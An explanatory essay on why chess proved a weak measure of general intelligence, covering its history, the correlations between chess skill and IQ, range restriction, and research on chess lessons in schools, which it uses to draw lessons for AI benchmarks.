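# What the failure of chess to measure general intelligence teaches about AI capability benchmarks

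## Why chess was taken as a test of intelligence

Chess has fixed rules, no dice and no hidden cards. For more than two centuries, many people in the West have taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and when engineers began to build computers, they applied the same reasoning to machines. People now reason in much the same way about AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare their systems. If a model does well on a test of "reasoning", people conclude that it can reason.

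Inferring ability from a score might work for people but not for machines, or for beginners but not for masters. The usual verdict that chess failed as a test of intelligence therefore combines several claims, some better supported than others.

### The case for chess

People associated chess with intelligence before computers existed. Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), describes a pastime of kings and scholars that seemed to demand both patient study and flashes of brilliance, so people widely took playing ability as a strong indicator of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces the game's prestige to a Western habit of treating logic as what separates humans from animals, which made a game of logic look like a game of pure mind. But an old magazine article quoted in *Chess in Science Magazines* (2020) dismisses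 the common belief that chess skill is evidence of "a superior intellect" as "exceedingly erroneous", partly because a game adds no new fact to the mind. And in 1907, according to Gobet and Charness's *Expertise in Chess* (2006), an early researcher named Cleveland already suspected that intellectual abilities might predict chess skill poorly.

For a long time only people could play a whole game of chess well, so to that extent it was safe to infer intelligence from good play. The best-known apparent exception, the Mechanical Turk, was a fraud. The Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1770 as a robed figure that seemed to play by clockwork, but a human player sat inside. It beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Most of the writers who tried to explain the Turk concluded that someone was hidden in it, though some reasoned badly. Edgar Allan Poe argued that a real machine would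 always win, so the Turk must contain a man because it sometimes lost. The first genuine chess machine, which the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, could play only one simple ending, king and rook against king.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the technical case for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), giving four reasons. The game's moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People generally think that playing it well takes thought. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine.

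The second reason is that chess has too many possible games for a machine to play perfectly by calculation. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A program would therefore need general principles and something like judgement, which is a large part of why chess seemed to require thinking.

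The third reason is easy to overstate. Shannon wrote that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Ensmenger reads this as a belief that mastery of chess indicates general intelligence, but Shannon's text leaves both options open. In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a version for the readers of *Scientific American*, Shannon (1950) made a more careful claim, that a match against a human opponent would give a clear measure of the machine's ability "in this type of reasoning". The same article calls the chess problem "of no importance in itself" and contrasts the machine's speed and accuracy with the flexibility, imagination and learning capacity of the human mind. Shannon mainly wanted a "wedge" into other problems, such as routing telephone calls, designing circuits and translating languages. This was a bet that the *techniques*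 would carry over, which did not require a good chess program to be clever at anything else.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers who wrote an early chess program, made the bolder claim. They considered chess the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Sources give different dates for this much-quoted line. Ensmenger's article credits it to a 1973 paper by Simon and the psychologist William Chase, while the slides of a talk, Ensmenger (2011), *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*, date it to 1958. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Newell, Shaw and Simon published their paper on chess programs that year. The date matters because no computer played chess well in 1958, so the three were guessing what a strong machine would have to contain,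 and they signaled this by writing "would seem".

### The fruit fly: laboratory or measure?

The other famous phrase comes from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician who headed the computing laboratory at Moscow's Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alexander Kronrod*. Kronrod called chess "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965. The American computer scientist John McCarthy, in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), places it "probably in 1966", during a year-long telegraph match between the Moscow institute's program and Stanford's. He suggests that Kronrod was answering physicists who resented the computer time that chess used up, so the remark may have begun as a defence of that use of computer time. Ensmenger admits that Kronrod's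 exact meaning is not entirely clear.

In notes from 1982 titled *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, McCarthy took the remark to mean that much of the work on making machines behave intelligently is best done by experimenting on chess. In the 1989 lecture, an imaginary questioner asks the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he does not study elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that flies breed a new generation in two weeks, that thousands of them fit in a bottle, and that they cost little to feed.

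Taken strictly, the comparison to a fly in that reply supports using chess as a convenient laboratory, not as a measure of ability. Psychologists used chess this way too. In *Skill in Chess*, a 1988 reprint of their 1973 paper, Simon and Chase say that psychology needs standard task environments just as genetics needs model organisms. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) lists the game's advantages for research: the choices are separate and purely mental, a computer can record and grade them, and a position offers a manageable number of them, about 37 on average.

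A study by the Dutch psychologist and chess master A. D. de Groot, which Shannon describes, shows what such a laboratory can yield. De Groot showed positions to chess masters and had them think aloud while they looked for the best move. In one typical case, a master examined 16 lines of play and only 44 positions in all, which tells us something about how experts narrow a search. Ross (2006), in *The Expert Mind*, reports that research on grandmasters has also given clues to how people become experts in other fields. Both are results about thinking that would hold even if chess masters were no more intelligent than other people.

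Using chess to measure intelligence, rather than to study how people think, means claiming that whoever has the higher chess score has more of the general ability. The two uses are easily confused. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* repeats a description of the game as the fruit fly of "cognition research and psychometrics", which covers both, since psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities. Researchers mostly kept the two uses separate. Gobet and Campitelli's *Intelligence and chess* describes two almost independent lines of work. One, following de Groot and Simon and Chase, examined how experts think and learn. The other, going back to the French psychologist Alfred Binet in 1894, examined the innate qualities that high skill might require. In AI, the use of chess as a measure seems to have prevailed, at least in Ensmenger's account, in which researchers settled on it as a representative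 measure of both human and computer intelligence.

Chess could be useful for laboratory research on intelligence and still be a poor measure of it. McCarthy's lecture describes intelligence as resting on a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers know, and compares chess with the board game Go to show that different tasks need different mechanisms. A chess player takes in the position as a whole, while a Go player has to split the board into groups of stones and analyse each group separately. Chess is useful in the laboratory as long as it draws on some of the mechanisms. To serve as a measure, it would have to draw on a fair sample of them and be impossible to play well without them. The second condition seemed safe because Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> ruled out calculating a game to its end. But a machine could still play very well by calculating part of the way,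 which is roughly how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

### Abilities, scores and how they relate

Psychologists use the term *construct* for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from behaviour. A teacher cannot see a child's reading comprehension, for example, but infers it from the child's answers to questions about a story. Intelligence and reasoning are also constructs, and winning a game of chess is a behaviour from which people have inferred them.

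*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a given construct, such as mathematical ability. If pupils who arrived in the country six months ago take a mathematics exam full of long word problems, their marks may depend more on their grasp of the language than on their mathematics. The same exam may work well for their classmates, so validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular group of test takers. This matters for chess because its test takers include both schoolchildren and machines.

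A *benchmark* gives every AI system the same tasks and scores them by the same rules, so the results can be compared. This does not ensure that the tasks are a good sample of the ability being tested, and systems trained on those same tasks will look more capable than they are.

Much of the evidence is reported as a *correlation*, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises. The square of r is the share of variance (a measure of how much people differ) that the two have in common. If height and weight correlate at 0.5 in some group of adults, they share 25 percent of their variance. If both also follow the usual bell curve, the taller of two people picked at random will be the heavier about two times in three. At a correlation of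 0.3, they share 9 percent, and the taller person is the heavier about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so a real correlation can still be a poor guide to any one person.

When many measures all correlate positively with one another, a single dimension, called a *general factor*, can often account for much of the variation in them. For example, a shop can sell shirts as small, medium and large because people with long arms also tend to have broad chests and thick necks. A single size captures most of that variation, though it fits some customers badly. People's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, and psychologists call their general factor g. This factor summarises the pattern in the scores but does not by itself explain what causes it. Chess skill can stand in for general intelligence only to the extent that it correlates with such a factor.

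Chess has an unusually good score of its own, the *Elo rating*, which statisticians work out from a player's wins, draws and losses against rated opponents. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula now in common use gives the stronger player an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>-d/400</sup>).

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. If two colleagues who play table tennis had ratings 200 points apart, the better one could expect to win about three games in four. After each game, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, so an upset moves it more than a routine win. A given lead predicts the same expected score at every level. Hayadan's *Studying mental processes in grandmaster chess players* illustrates this with Garry Kasparov, who at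 2812 could expect roughly the same share of points against the hundredth-ranked player in the world, at 2616, as a club player at 1200 could against one at 1000. Few human skills are measured on so fine a scale. The rating is based entirely on chess results, so other evidence is needed to connect it to intelligence, though its precision makes it tempting to assume the connection.

A *language model*, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is an AI system trained mainly on text. The same model may draft a letter, write a program and work through a geometry problem. A *chess engine* such as Stockfish only plays chess, so its chess score can't be compared with its scores on other tasks. A language model can take hundreds of different tests, so researchers can compare its scores across them, as psychologists have long done with people.

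### What the inference has to answer

Anyone who wants to infer general ability from the score of a schoolchild, a grandmaster or a language model needs to answer four questions.

- **Do scores go together?** If chess measures intelligence in people, stronger players should also do better on tests of reasoning and memory. The counterpart for AI is whether models that lead on one benchmark lead on others.
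- **How does the player do the task?** Two players can find the same move, one by understanding the position and the other by checking millions of continuations or by remembering the answer. The score is the same, and what one may conclude from it is not.
- **Does training carry over?** Chess lessons might improve a child's mathematics, or only the child's chess. The second result would not disqualify chess as a test, since people can also practise for an intelligence test without becoming more intelligent, but it would make a score that came from heavy practice weaker evidence of anything wider.
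- **Does the score predict anything outside the test?** An employer who hires on a test result is betting that it does, and can find out by comparing the scores with how well people, or AI systems, later do the job.

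## How closely chess skill tracks cognitive ability in people

Psychologists have been giving intelligence tests to chess players for about a century to see whether stronger players score higher, and for most of that time their results disagreed. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik compared eight grandmasters with people who did not play and found no difference in general intelligence or visual memory. In 1992 Frydman and Lynn found that elite young players in Belgium scored well above average for their age, and that the stronger players among them scored higher than the weaker ones. K. Anders Ericsson, who argued that expertise comes from long and deliberate practice, wrote with two colleagues in 2007 that "there is no correlation between IQ and expert performance" in chess and several other fields.

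Chance could explain some of this disagreement, because many of the studies tested only 20 or 30 people. If the true correlation were 0.24, a study of 25 players could easily report a correlation anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.6. One team might then conclude that intelligence is irrelevant to chess and another that it matters a great deal, even if neither made a mistake.

### The pooled studies

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, conducted a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, giving larger studies more weight. They went through 2,287 articles and found 19 studies that measured both chess skill and some cognitive ability. These covered 1,779 people in 26 separate samples and yielded 82 correlations, 79 percent of them positive. The table gives the averages, each with an interval of values that are reasonably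 compatible with the data.

| Ability | Average correlation with chess skill | 95% interval | Variance in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on learned knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 6% |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 5% |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 | 6% |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 | 6% |
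| Average of the four abilities above | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.28 | 6% |
| Full-scale IQ | 0.10 | -0.19 to 0.38 | about 1% |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12% |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 3% |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 2% |

The first four abilities all correlate about equally with chess skill. This is roughly what we would expect if chess skill depended a little on whatever these tests have in common and not heavily on any one ability.

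For the last three rows, Burgoyne and colleagues sorted the same tests by content, and here the differences are larger. Numerical ability has the strongest correlation of the three and visuospatial ability the weakest, although people often think a chess player's great gift is for picturing the board. The numerical figure comes mostly from children, who make up 1,212 of the 1,331 people behind it. The results from the two adult samples differ. Numerical ability correlated with chess rating at 0.38 to 0.45 among the Austrian tournament players in a 2007 study by Grabner, Stern and Neubauer, but at only 0.12 in a smaller German sample.

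Full-scale IQ is an exception among these measures. A score that combines several abilities should correlate with chess skill about as well as its parts do, but its average correlation is only 0.10, and the interval around it easily includes zero. This average combines only six correlations from 216 people. One of the six, from a group of 23 children, is -0.51. Without it, the average rises to 0.24 and is statistically significant. That change alone doesn't justify excluding the result, so we need to look at who these children were.

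### The elite children

In *Does chess need intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) tested 57 children from chess clubs at four schools in Oxfordshire, England. The children took four parts of a standard IQ test, in which they defined words, copied patterns with coloured blocks, searched for symbols and repeated strings of digits. They also took a 55-item test of chess rules and puzzles, and the researchers estimated how many hours each child had spent on chess.

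In the whole group, IQ correlated with the chess test at 0.55, far above the average in the meta-analysis, and practice correlated with it at 0.90. Age and gender together accounted for 43 percent of the variance in chess scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57 percent, and then adding practice raised it to 86 percent. The children with higher IQs had also practised more, possibly because winning early games gave them more reason to keep playing, so some of the apparent effect of IQ may have come through practice.

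The correlation of -0.51 comes from the 23 boys in this group who played in competitions. They were the best players, and their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children. Among these boys, however, those with higher IQs tended to have lower chess ratings. They had also practised less, and practice correlated strongly with rating. Once Bilalić and colleagues controlled for practice, the remaining effect of IQ was small enough to be due to chance. Among the same boys, the correlations between IQ and the three other measures of chess skill ranged from -0.21 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

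How boys got into this group can explain the pattern. A boy could reach competition standard by learning quickly or by practising a great deal, and those with more ordinary IQs had mostly done it by practice. Such selection can produce a negative correlation even when both qualities help. If a college admits only students who are excellent at mathematics or music, its best mathematicians will tend to be weaker musicians, even if the two talents are unrelated or go together in the wider population.

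So 0.24 is arguably the better estimate for IQ too, though it rests on five small studies.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means for one person

A chess score is easier to interpret as evidence of a player's cognitive ability when both are measured on the same scale. The *standard deviation* is the usual measure of how widely people are spread around an average. IQ tests set it at 15 points, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average.

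Suppose a player is 2 standard deviations above average in chess, which puts her ahead of about 98 percent of the group. The best guess at her cognitive ability is the correlation multiplied by her chess score:

0.24 × 2 = 0.48 standard deviations above average, or about 7 IQ points.

The guess is also very uncertain. The spread of IQs among players with her chess score is

15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6 points.

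Knowing a player's chess skill narrows the spread around the best guess of their cognitive ability by less than half a point, from an initial 15 IQ points. When two players are picked at random, the stronger one also has the higher cognitive ability about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if skill and ability were unrelated.

"Average" here means the average of the people in these studies. In the five studies that reported it, their mean IQ was 120.5, compared with 100 in the general population. Our player's estimated IQ would therefore be about 128, but most of her lead over the general population would come from belonging to the kind of group that takes part in chess research, and only 7 points from how well she plays.

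### Age, rank and the type of test

The correlation averages 0.24 but differs greatly between kinds of player. Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. The correlation was 0.32 in players without an official ranking and 0.14 in ranked players.

Intelligence may help beginners and then matter less as players improve. David Hambrick, who co-wrote the paper, gives a plausible reason in Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016). A genius may become a skilled player fairly easily, while someone of average intelligence takes longer but may overcome the limitation with enough practice and knowledge. Strong players seem to rely heavily on patterns stored in memory, which would spare them some of the reasoning that a beginner has to do.

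Nobody can tell from these data whether age, skill or the type of test produced the higher correlation, because the three overlap. All the adults were ranked players, while most of the young people were not. Researchers measured skill by chess rating for ranked players and by a chess test for nearly all the unranked ones. Solving puzzles alone against the clock resembles an IQ test much more than tournament play does, so the test format could account for part of the higher correlation.

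Comparing only ranked players removes two of the three differences. The correlation was then 0.27 for young people and 0.11 for adults, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When Burgoyne and colleagues split the samples at an average rating of 2000, roughly where players begin to count as experts, the correlation was -0.10 above 2000 and 0.10 below it, which could also be due to chance. The adult figures are also much less certain than those for young people, because only 212 of the 1,604 people in the fluid-reasoning analysis were adults.

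### When everyone in the sample is good

Burgoyne points to another possible reason for the weak correlation among ranked players. People who are bad at chess tend to give it up, so those who remain may all be fairly bright. Burgoyne compares this to basketball, where height matters but has almost no correlation with points scored among the world's best players, because short people rarely get that far.

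When the people in a study differ little from one another on some measure, that measure's correlation with others usually shrinks. This is called *range restriction*, and it can distort other findings too. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić point out in *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (2014) that the international chess federation's rating list leaves out much of the range of skill. Researchers who relied on the list found that players peak at about 43, whereas earlier work had put the peak at about 35.

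Statisticians have a standard correction for range restriction, known as Thorndike's Case 2. If r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the spread in the full population divided by the spread in the narrow group, the corrected correlation is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

In the ranked samples that Burgoyne and colleagues analysed for fluid reasoning, the standard deviation of chess ratings averaged 148 points, which they compare with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The ratio of the larger figure to the smaller, u, is about 1.35. Correcting for the narrower range of ratings in these samples raises the correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill from 0.14 to about 0.19.

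But 200 may be the wrong figure to use. When Arpad Elo designed the system, 200 points described how much one player's performance varies from game to game. How much players differ from each other depends on which players are counted. The standard deviation was 273 in a sample of 30 German club players and 54 in a sample of 27 titled players. If the true figure for all players were 300, the corrected correlation would be about 0.28. The figure would have to be about 350 for the corrected correlation among ranked players to reach the 0.32 found among unranked players.

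The correction for range restriction assumes that an extra point of chess rating goes with the same difference in ability at every level. If ability matters more among weak players than among strong ones, the correlation across the whole range would be higher than the corrected figure. Range restriction could explain much of the gap in correlation between ranked and unranked players. Chess is still not a good intelligence test, because even a correlation of 0.28 leaves 92 percent of the variance unshared.

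Measurement error also weakens correlations, because people's scores vary from day to day. If chess ratings and ability tests are both as reliable as Burgoyne and colleagues assume, correcting for this error would raise the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.27.

### Players, non-players and practice

Comparing serious chess players with people who do not play avoids the problem of the narrow range of skill among serious players. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the academic selection argument*, pooled seven such studies, with 485 people in total. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, equivalent to about 7 IQ points. A randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64 percent of the time.

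If the groups are equal in size, a difference of d standard deviations between chess players and non-players corresponds to a correlation of d / √(d² + 4). The observed difference of 0.49 is therefore equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, which supports the earlier result but does not suggest a stronger relationship.

Sala and colleagues wanted to test Ericsson's suggestion that experts in law or physics might score well on intelligence tests only because universities had used similar tests to decide whom to train. Chess clubs set no entrance exam, so the suggestion cannot explain why chess players score higher. The players' lead also shrinks only to 0.38 without the one study that did not match players and non-players on education. The comparison cannot establish the direction of cause. Chess may attract able people, able people may be less likely to give it up, or playing may raise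 test scores.

Following players over many years shows more clearly how ability and practice work together. In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) did this with 90 Austrian players, the group that Grabner and colleagues had tested earlier. They found that intelligence and practice both helped and that the two interacted. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. The University of Graz, where one of the researchers works, adds that numerical intelligence helped most and visuospatial thinking hardly at all, and that neither could replace practice.

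If that is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of chess skill is due to intelligence. A crop needs both water and fertiliser, and how much the fertiliser helps depends on the rainfall. The correlation between fertiliser and harvest will therefore differ between regions, just as the correlation between ability and chess skill differs between samples of players.

The statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the finding in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022). He objects that the players volunteered in response to an offer of information about their own intelligence, and that they took the IQ test only once, in 2003 or 2004, although the ratings run from 1994 to 2016. He also objects that the analysis treated each player's roughly 20 ratings as if they came from 20 different people. Wiesend applied the same method to 90 players from a German database and found that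 playing more games went with a higher rating. When he let the curve differ between players, the effect almost vanished in adults. The journal rejected his critique and left the original paper unchanged.

Wiesend's reanalysis casts doubt on the effect of practice, which Vaci and colleagues measured by counting tournament games. It cannot directly test the effect of intelligence, because the German database contains no IQ scores. But the objection about repeated ratings also applies to intelligence. Vaci and colleagues had only 90 people's IQs to compare, no matter how many ratings they collected, so the interaction is best treated as a plausible finding that needs repeating in a larger group.

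In *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, Petrova (2026) reports on a newer study of 51 Mexican university students with 6 to 24 months of chess training. Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues showed the students chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. Their recall of positions from real games accounted for 35 percent of the variation in their chess skill. Tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict skill. Working memory correlated with skill, but did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers took recall of real positions into account.

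This is weak evidence that general ability hardly matters even to novices, because remembering real chess positions is itself a chess skill. Among the Oxfordshire children, a similar task correlated with the chess test at 0.87, so the two were nearly interchangeable. One measure of chess skill should predict another better than a general memory test does, and a modest effect of working memory would be easy to miss with only 51 students.

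### A poor measure of something that matters

Whether 0.24 counts as weak depends partly on how closely purpose-built mental tests agree with each other. Sala and colleagues list approximate correlations between several such tests and full-scale IQ. The correlation is 0.80 for Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete abstract patterns. It is 0.46 for a planning puzzle called the Tower of London, 0.41 for mentally rotating shapes, and 0.38 for remembering a sequence of tapped blocks. For a card-sorting test it is 0.30 (ignoring the sign, since the test counts errors). The correlation for chess is lower than all of these, though not far below that of the card-sorting test.

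The results from the Oxfordshire children complicate this ranking. The four parts of their IQ test correlated with one another at between 0.32 and 0.51, with an average of about 0.45. The chess test correlated with the same four parts at 0.26, 0.28, 0.50 and 0.58, an average of about 0.41, which is nearly as high. Some of that may be due to the brighter children's extra practice, but whether chess measures intelligence still seems to depend on who is tested. Chess skill can be a passable indicator of intelligence in a school club and close to useless among masters. Correlations between AI benchmarks similarly depend on which models researchers include.

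Measuring someone's ability means inferring it from their score, and a correlation of 0.24 is very weak for that purpose. Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on Raven's matrices has an expected IQ 24 points above average, with a standard deviation of 9 points around that estimate. For someone equally far above average in chess skill, the expected IQ is 7 points above average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

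Explaining why some people play chess better than others only requires knowing whether cognitive ability makes a difference, so even a small correlation can matter a good deal. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability "contributes meaningfully to individual differences in chess skill", and their numbers support this, at least as a description of who plays well. About 9 percent of any group have IQs more than 20 points above the group's average. At a correlation of 0.24, that share roughly doubles, to about 19 percent, among people 2 standard deviations above average in chess. A school that filled an advanced class with chess players of that standard would get about twice as many children above the 20-point threshold as it would by choosing at random, but about four in five of the class would still fall below it.

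## Why learning chess rarely improves other skills

Chess skill correlates modestly with cognitive ability, but this does not show whether playing chess makes people cleverer. Several countries have put chess on the school curriculum partly in the hope that it does. Supporters argue that chess strengthens concentration and planning because it demands so much of both, and that children then do better in mathematics. To test this, researchers have to teach chess to children who would not otherwise have learned it and see what else improves. Research on expertise gives some reason to expect little improvement, because most of what a strong player knows is about chess.

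### What a chess player learns

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. An exceptional memory could have explained the master's result, so Chase and Simon repeated the test with the pieces arranged at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

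Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but they fit more into each one. An item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, which Chase and Simon called a *chunk*. Similarly, most people can repeat all 30 letters of a short sentence after a glance, but not 30 letters in random order.

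Players in the experiment placed several pieces quickly and then paused, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. A later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported that boundary but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 experiment. The theory now includes *templates* to account for these chunks. Templates are larger structures in long-term memory, with a fixed core, such as the pawn formation typical of an opening, and open slots for the pieces that vary from game to game.

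In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) compared human players with a computer simulation and found support for the usual estimate that masters need about 50,000 of these patterns, or chunks. That is roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. Each chunk also seems to be tied to particular squares. When Gobet and Simon flipped positions from left to right, which almost never changes who is winning, players remembered them less well, and recall in the simulation fell from 65 to 53 percent. So some of a player's knowledge does not carry over even to the mirror image of a familiar position.

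The original result for random boards came from only three players, and other experiments contradicted it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 such experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more randomly placed pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the original, in which the master placed two pieces correctly and the beginner three. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher remembered about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a board from a real game.

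Experts in other fields also recall random material from their own field better than less skilled people do. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise correlated with recall of random material at 0.41, or 0.29 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of studies with weak results to go unpublished.

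Chunks can also explain masters' small advantage on random boards, since a few familiar patterns turn up by chance on any shuffled board and a master recognises more of them. In Gobet and Simon's simulation, recall of random positions improved as more chunks were learned, with no other improvement to memory. They also ruled out better general memory as a cause, because the few existing studies had found no link between chess skill and general ability. Later pooled studies did find a modest link, including one with short-term memory, which weakens that argument. General memory may explain part of the small advantage on random boards, but it can hardly explain the much larger one on real boards.

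### Shared elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth described experiments in which people practised one task and then took a test on another. In one, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a good deal at judging rectangles, but less at judging other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads from one task to another only where the two share elements. For example, someone who remembers what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can use that memory to judge the area of a triangle.

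Psychologists call this the *common-elements theory*, and they distinguish two kinds of transfer, or carrying a skill from one task to another. *Near transfer* is between closely related tasks, such as using two different makes of smartphone, and *far transfer* is between loosely related ones, such as learning Latin and learning mathematics. The theory implies that near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

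Pupils who take chess lessons learn patterns of pieces and how to respond to them, and a mathematics test requires almost none of that knowledge. Chess and mathematics do share a little arithmetic (a bishop is worth about three pawns), some geometry and the experience of working from given facts to a solution. Chess has even less in common with a reading test. Chess lessons should therefore improve pupils' chess a great deal, their mathematics slightly and their reading hardly at all.

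An hour of advanced chess lessons should help with other subjects even less than an hour of beginner lessons, because what players learn becomes more specialised as they improve. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) review research that found skills transfer only partly even within a field. Chess experts lose some of their strength in openings they do not normally play, and cardiologists and neurologists lose some of their skill in each other's specialty.

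People who favour chess in schools usually think that the game strengthens general abilities such as attention, working memory and reasoning, which then help with everything else. If they are right, chess lessons should improve reading as well as mathematics.

A study of mathematicians fits the view that expertise is narrow. In *Mathematical expertise*, Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023) compared 115 mathematics experts with 109 novices of similar age and education. The experts remembered meaningful mathematical material better and were more creative in mathematics, but they were no more creative in general. The researchers did not assign people to study mathematics, however, and only experiments that assign people to lessons can test what training does.

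### What happens when schools teach chess

Experiments on chess lessons appear to support the general-ability view. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combines 24 studies, with 40 measured effects, covering 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. On average, the chess pupils scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, enough to put a typical chess pupil above about 63 percent of the comparison group. This is a modest effect for a school programme, since half of all educational interventions achieve at least 0.40, according to ChessBase's research summary, *Chess instruction in schools*.

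*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports an effect of 0.38 for mathematics (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.53) and 0.25 for reading and writing (0.13 to 0.37). The effect is larger for mathematics, as the common-elements theory predicts, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect on reading and writing is harder for the theory to explain, because chess has so little in common with them. Either chess strengthens some general ability, or something other than chess was helping these pupils.

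Most of the studies cannot distinguish these possibilities because they used a *passive control group*, whose members carried on with their ordinary school day. Suppose that two classes average 50 on a mathematics test in September, with a standard deviation of 10. One class gets a weekly visit from a chess expert. The visits are new and exciting, so the children like school more and work a little harder, in mathematics too. Their teacher has heard that chess helps with mathematics, so she expects progress and encourages them more. In June the chess class averages 55 and the other class 52. The gap of 3 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, looks like a benefit of chess.

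Suppose a third class has weekly visits from a checkers expert and averages 54 in June. This class is an *active control group*, which does a different activity under the same conditions, so that novelty and expectations are the same as in the chess class. It finishes 2 points ahead of the class with no visits, so a new and enjoyable activity was worth 2 points whatever the game. Only the remaining point of the chess class's 3-point lead, or 0.1 standard deviations, is specific to chess. A head teacher who is happy with the 3 points could get most of them from another activity that children enjoy.

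An active control group can also hide a real benefit. If checkers and chess both teach children to plan ahead, and planning helps in mathematics, comparing the two groups will not show that benefit. The best experiments therefore include both active and passive control groups.

Only one of the 24 studies had an active control group. It measured visual and spatial abilities, not mathematics, and found an effect of 0.10. One study is too little to show that the benefit of chess shrinks as experiments improve, so Sala and Gobet's argument that it does relies largely on two other kinds of training with many more active controls. For music lessons, the average effect was 0.25 against passive control groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory exercises, which train people to hold and update information in their heads, it was 0.18 against passive groups and 0.05 against active ones.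 Those exercises still produced near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls. Ángel Blanch also criticised the designs of chess-instruction research in 2022.

Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments in Italy with both kinds of control group. In the first, 233 third- and fourth-graders had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or neither, and then tried six mathematics problems. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the checkers group 1.75 and the remaining pupils 1.83, differences that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment involved 52 pupils in three classes. One class had 15 hours of chess and another had 15 hours of Go in place of some mathematics and science lessons, while the third had only ordinary lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go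 class 1.63 and the third class 2.60. The difference between the chess class and the third class could again easily be due to chance.

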